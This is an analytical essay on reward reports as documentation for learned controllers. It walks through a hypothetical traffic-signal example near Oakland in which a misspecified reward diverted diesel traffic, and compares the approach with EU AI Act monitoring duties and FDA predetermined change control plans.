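Somebody has to decide that a reward function should change before engineers build and test a new one. Minnesota's drivers waited years until the legislature forced that decision. The reward report is the most detailed proposal for making such decisions routine, but its main traffic example is hypothetical. The laws closest to requiring something similar either do not apply yet or cover medical devices.

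### The six parts of a reward report

Gilbert and colleagues introduced the reward report in their 2022 white paper. In the fuller version Gilbert and colleagues published a year later, it has six parts:

| Part | What the operator writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the performance metrics, the oversight metrics and known failures |
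| Institutional interface | Which agencies and people the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How engineers built the reward, what the controller observes, and how they collect data and retrain |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, and the standards the system has to meet |
| System maintenance | How often to review the report, which events force an earlier review, and a changelog |

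The last part matters most for drift. It sets a reporting cadence, the planned interval between reviews, and lists update triggers, the events that force a review sooner. A trigger could be an oversight metric that crosses a safety threshold, or a request from a named group with the power to demand an audit. The changelog gives the date of each update, what prompted it and what the operators learned. Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to write down what they expect a change to do, so that they can compare the prediction with the result at the next review.

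A model card describes a finished model's recommended use, accuracy and known ethical problems. Engineers can reuse a face detector's card wherever they use the detector. A reward report covers a single deployment, and designers start writing it before launch. The same traffic signal policy would need a new report at another junction, where the streets, drivers and agencies differ.

### A hypothetical controller at a real freeway exit

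Gilbert and colleagues set their traffic example at a real exit, from State Route 24 to Telegraph Avenue, near the border between Oakland and Berkeley in California. The controller's deployment there is hypothetical, as are the meetings and complaints described below.

In the example, automated cars near the exit subscribe to a central controller over the mobile network. The controller recommends lanes and accelerations to them, so that they smooth out stop-and-go waves for the human drivers around them. Its reward at time $t$ is

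$$r(t) = \lVert v_{\text{des}}\rVert - \lVert v_{\text{des}} - v(t)\rVert - \alpha \sum_i \max\left[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\right]$$

Here $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second (about 56 mph) and $v(t)$ is the actual speed of the traffic. The headway $h_i$ is the time gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle in front of it. Any gap shorter than $h_{\max} = 1$ second brings a penalty, with weight $\alpha = 0.1$. The constant first term discourages collisions, because the controller stops collecting it when a collision ends the simulated run early.

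Suppose traffic moves at 20 metres per second and three automated cars have headways of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 seconds. The reward is then

$$25 - 5 - 0.1 \times (0.4 + 0.2 + 0) = 19.94$$

Together, the two short gaps incur a penalty of only 0.06, which the controller could offset by raising the traffic's speed by 0.06 metres per second. The formula has no term for different kinds of vehicle or for streets beyond the exit. The weight given to later rewards also halves about every two minutes, so the controller learns practically nothing from gradual changes of route.

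### Who meets, and when

The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) runs the hypothetical controller. Caltrans officials meet the Public Works Departments of Berkeley and Oakland about every six weeks, and each meeting requires all three agencies to attend. The agencies check that the controller is operating safely and as Caltrans intended, and the cities can contest its performance. Engineers retrain the controller after each regular meeting.

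The most important trigger for a review is a collision or a near miss. Several others correspond to changes in traffic or priorities:

| Trigger | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| The number, type or abilities of automated vehicles change substantially | Conditions |
| Many people start using a new mode of transport whose behaviour nobody knows yet | Conditions |
| A city passes an ordinance, or Caltrans adopts a statute, that alters a design assumption | Priorities |
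| The staff of either Public Works Department changes significantly | Priorities |
| A public vote reforms a city's government | Authority |

A security breach, a significant shift in an oversight metric and a change to the meeting schedule are also grounds for review. Staffing changes are a trigger because new managers can prioritize buses over cars without waiting for an ordinance.

None of these triggers has a numerical threshold. Caltrans and the cities are supposed to agree on what counts as significant, and they could use a statistical alarm for any metric they measure weekly.

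### Six versions in eight months

The example's changelog runs from October 2020 to June 2021:

| Version | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 October 2020 | Designers write the first report after tests in simulation |
| 0.2 | 1 January 2021 | The controller starts work on the road, and the agencies agree to meet every six weeks |
| 0.3 | 14 February 2021 | Engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain |
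| 0.4 | 1 April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the controller slows diesel vehicles. The agencies add oversight metrics and leave the reward alone |
| 0.5 | 15 May 2021 | Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and change nothing |
| 0.6 | 12 June 2021 | Residents complain, and the cities call an emergency meeting |

The February change began when the controller earned a lower reward on the road than in simulation. The engineers considered whether the simulated drivers were unrealistic or the simulated road was too short for stop-and-go waves to form. The drivers matched data from 2019, so the engineers lengthened the road, which Gilbert and colleagues call extending the planning horizon. The gap between simulation and reality then seemed to disappear.

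The reward gave no such warning about diesel vehicles. In April the agencies knew the controller was slowing these vehicles, but saw no increase in accidents or driver complaints. They decided to track diesel throughput and congestion without rewarding either. By June, diesel vehicles were driving through residential areas around Emeryville, a city west of the exit, and residents complained of much more noise and slightly dirtier air. The emergency meeting came 72 days after the April entry. Even then, the controller was within the desired thresholds on the key performance metrics.

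The agencies set up a Diesel Vehicle Taskforce and gave it two regular meetings to recommend changes, so its recommendations would have been due in early August. It had two proposals to consider. Emeryville could restrict diesel vehicles on residential streets, or engineers could change the training environment so that the controller learned to behave properly around these vehicles.

The fault was an original misspecification that the agencies found late. Gilbert and colleagues write that every earlier version had slowed diesel vehicles, beginning with 0.1. From outside, the fault looks like drift because the complaints started more than five months after launch and traffic on the residential streets had changed. The harm to residents did grow through exogenous feedback, as drivers gradually changed their routes. Under the agreed schedule, engineers would have retrained the controller several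 times by June, but retraining did not help because the reward had no term for diesel traffic.

The sample document has some inconsistencies. Its changelog first mentions the diesel problem in version 0.4, but its list of known failures dates the first record to version 0.3. The list also has diesel congestion rising, whereas the May entry has it falling. And an hour of simulation in steps of 0.2 seconds takes 18,000 steps, not the 1,800 in the text.

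These errors are harmless in an illustration, but the first would matter in a real investigation. If the agencies knew about the problem in February, they waited 118 days rather than 72. February is also when the engineers lengthened the simulated road, so an investigator who relied on that date might blame the wrong change.

### A fault that the agencies recorded and left alone

Caltrans has a great deal of discretion. It runs the controller, decides when to update the training data, and judges whether a shift in an oversight metric warrants a new report and whether that report includes records of public comments. Berkeley and Oakland can call an emergency meeting, but Emeryville has no seat, so its residents had to complain to two neighbouring cities. The general template suggests giving some group the power to demand an audit, but the example does not specify which group.

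The agencies also had a metric for the diesel problem and did not act on it. The lack of complaints in April was weak evidence that the problem was harmless, and the people who eventually complained were residents rather than drivers. A numerical trigger might have helped. Suppose the agencies had agreed at the April meeting that a 15% fall in diesel traffic (an invented figure) would require them to either change the specification or publish their reasons for keeping it. If diesel traffic fell that much in May, they would have had to decide four weeks before the emergency meeting.

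More frequent reviews would not necessarily be better. Three agencies have to prepare for each meeting, and engineers have to retrain and retest afterwards. On Interstate 24, a new version spends about a month in a test environment, which would take up most of a six-week cycle. Drivers may also take months to respond to a change, so if engineers revise the controller at every meeting, the effects of one version will appear while another is running.

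Public participation takes staff time as well. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) compares AI documentation with the environmental impact statements that American agencies have written since the 1970s. The law required agencies to answer every comment, relevant or not. For a 1977 statement on an oil reserve in Texas, the comments and replies filled fifteen pages. A project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Answering them at five minutes each would take one person nearly three years.

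Mehta and colleagues argue that agencies rarely have the staff for this, and that impact statements often ended up justifying a project's effects instead of holding anyone responsible for them. They see a similar danger in Canada's assessments of government algorithms, which rely on yes-or-no questions. An agency can confirm that it has a process for unexpected effects without describing the design choices that might cause them.

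In this critique, Gilbert, Mehta and Rogers concede that reward reports fall short of tracking a system's performance over time. Gilbert also helped write the original proposal. The three recommend sorting users' feedback by standard measures so that each new report can draw on it. For example, a road agency could count complaints by street, hour and type, and chart the totals.

### Replies to these objections

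Gilbert and colleagues let the frequency of reviews depend on the domain and its weak points, so an agency could meet every six weeks during a trial and once a year afterwards. A review can also end without a revision, as the May meeting did, which avoids the work of a new release, though the meeting itself still takes work.

Gilbert and colleagues propose outside scrutiny to address the problem of discretion. Third parties could audit reward reports, and people harmed by the system could use them in court as "design receipts". A negligence claim depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, so a resident of Emeryville could cite the April entry as evidence that the agencies knew about the diesel problem 72 days before they acted.

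But the threat of litigation also gives officials a reason to write less. If Caltrans expected a court to read the changelog, it might record the April finding vaguely or leave it out, and nobody else in the example has the power to correct the entry. A rule letting each city add its own dissent would partly remedy this.

In the story, Caltrans officials consulted the changelog in June and connected the traffic around Emeryville with the slowing of diesel vehicles. Without those entries, they would have had only noise complaints from a city where the controller does not operate. Recording a fault and ignoring it is therefore better than not recording it. But Gilbert and colleagues invented the story, so it illustrates how a changelog could help and is not evidence that one has.

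### Does any running system keep one?

There seems to be no public example of an operator keeping a reward report for a running controller. An agency could be keeping one privately, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody does. On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that many questions remain about how the reward report framework applies to different systems. They planned a workshop where people could try it and criticise it, and Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* introduces it to students.

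The sample reports on real systems have outside authors. One covers MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. It is a real learned system, though it predicts ratings from data instead of learning by trial and error. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed its changelog from a published history, and the changelog includes an actual revision of the objective. Before version 4.0, the site ordered films by predicted rating alone. Since then it has used

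$$\text{score} = 0.9 \times \text{rank}(\hat r) + 0.1 \times \text{rank}(p)$$

where $\hat r$ is the rating the program predicts for this user and $p$ the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days. Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Suppose one film has ranks of 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.30 for popularity, and another has 0.92 and 0.90. The first film came out ahead under the old formula, but under the new one it scores 0.885 and the second 0.918.

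The developers added popularity because they had evidence that it made users more satisfied. That evidence does not show whether the old objective had drifted. Users might have preferred the new formula in 1997 too, and the changelog has no comparison from that time.

Another sample report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022. Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with its designers, but as of January 2023 Meta had not published how often it would retrain the chatbot, and the designers had not specified any event that would prompt a review. The parts of the report most useful for detecting drift therefore contain very little information.

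### What European law will require

Reward reports are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, will make monitoring and some reviews compulsory for certain traffic systems. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the transport association ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of what the 2027 date covers. A second group of duties, for AI in products such as machines and vehicles, starts on 2 August 2028.

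Some learned signal controllers will not count as safety components. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A speed-limit controller like the one on Interstate 24 would probably count as high-risk in Europe, because its purpose includes slowing drivers before they reach a queue. A controller that only chooses green times is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that it optimises performance, while separate equipment enforces the minimum green and prevents conflicting signals. This argument becomes stronger the more an agency relies on safety guards. A signal that keeps pedestrians waiting far too long, but never endangers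 them, might then not be subject to the high-risk duties.

The start date of the exclusion for performance optimisation is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028, but according to the regulation's preamble, the part of the Act containing this exclusion applies to systems such as traffic control from December 2027. An agency should settle the date with a lawyer before relying on the exclusion.

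The provider of a qualifying system, usually its developer, must monitor the system's performance after launch according to a written plan. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template, but lawmakers dropped this to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation.

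This monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as safety, accuracy and human oversight. It would catch some faults in a reward function, but a controller could meet all the requirements while running plan A at a junction where the council now prefers plan B. An agency that wants to detect changes in priorities would have to add a check for them to the monitoring plan.

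The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers of road-traffic systems carry out the assessment themselves, so they have some of the discretion that Caltrans has in the Californian example.

Yearly retraining on an unchanged reward is easy to plan for and would probably not count as a substantial modification. Adding a pedestrian term to the reward might count if the first assessment treated the controller purely as a way to reduce vehicle delay. The Act explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after launch if the provider specified those changes in the first assessment. An agency that expects its priorities to change therefore has a reason to describe possible new weights in that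 assessment.

A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. An agency with a drifted reward might therefore put off a revision to avoid the paperwork. Under the original 2024 Act, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure for planned changes. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device has to apply again. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the agreed method. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority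 over such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

The procedure applies only to medical devices, but a city could copy its structure. A plan has three parts, which might look like this for the invented junction ten years after launch:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the junction |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The weight on a pedestrian-hour may move between 0 and 4, and the weight on a thousand stops between 4 and 10 |
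| Modification protocol | Retrain ten times on current traffic, judge the results by the city's full costs, allow at most 12 extra vehicle-hours of delay, and run the new version in shadow mode for a month |
| Impact assessment | Which weights lead to a different signal plan, who gains and loses, and how staff would restore the old version |

With only plans A and B available, the junction switches to plan B when the value of a pedestrian-hour rises above a threshold. That threshold is 1 if stops count as 4, and about 1.4 if they count as 10. Reviewers could therefore examine both possible outcomes before approving the whole range of weights. If the council later raised the value of a pedestrian-hour from 0.5 to 2, engineers could start retraining the next day. A real controller would have many more possible behaviours, so reviewers would have to test a grid of weights and accept some risk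 at the weights in between.

Under such a plan, an outside reviewer would approve the range of weights and the tests, and elected officials would choose a weight within that range. In the Californian example, the same three agencies largely make both decisions. The city would have to find a reviewer, since the FDA has no role in traffic control. A neighbouring city whose streets might receive diverted traffic would be a good candidate for the panel.

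Easier revision also makes it easier to follow every reversal of a policy like the federal carbon measure, and drivers would have to get used to new signal timings each time. The plan could prevent this by requiring a minimum interval between changes, with an exception for safety.

Changes made under an FDA plan generally have to keep the device within its original intended use. A similar rule at the junction would allow new weights on delay, stops and pedestrian waiting, but adding a term for night-time noise would require the reviewer to reassess the whole specification.
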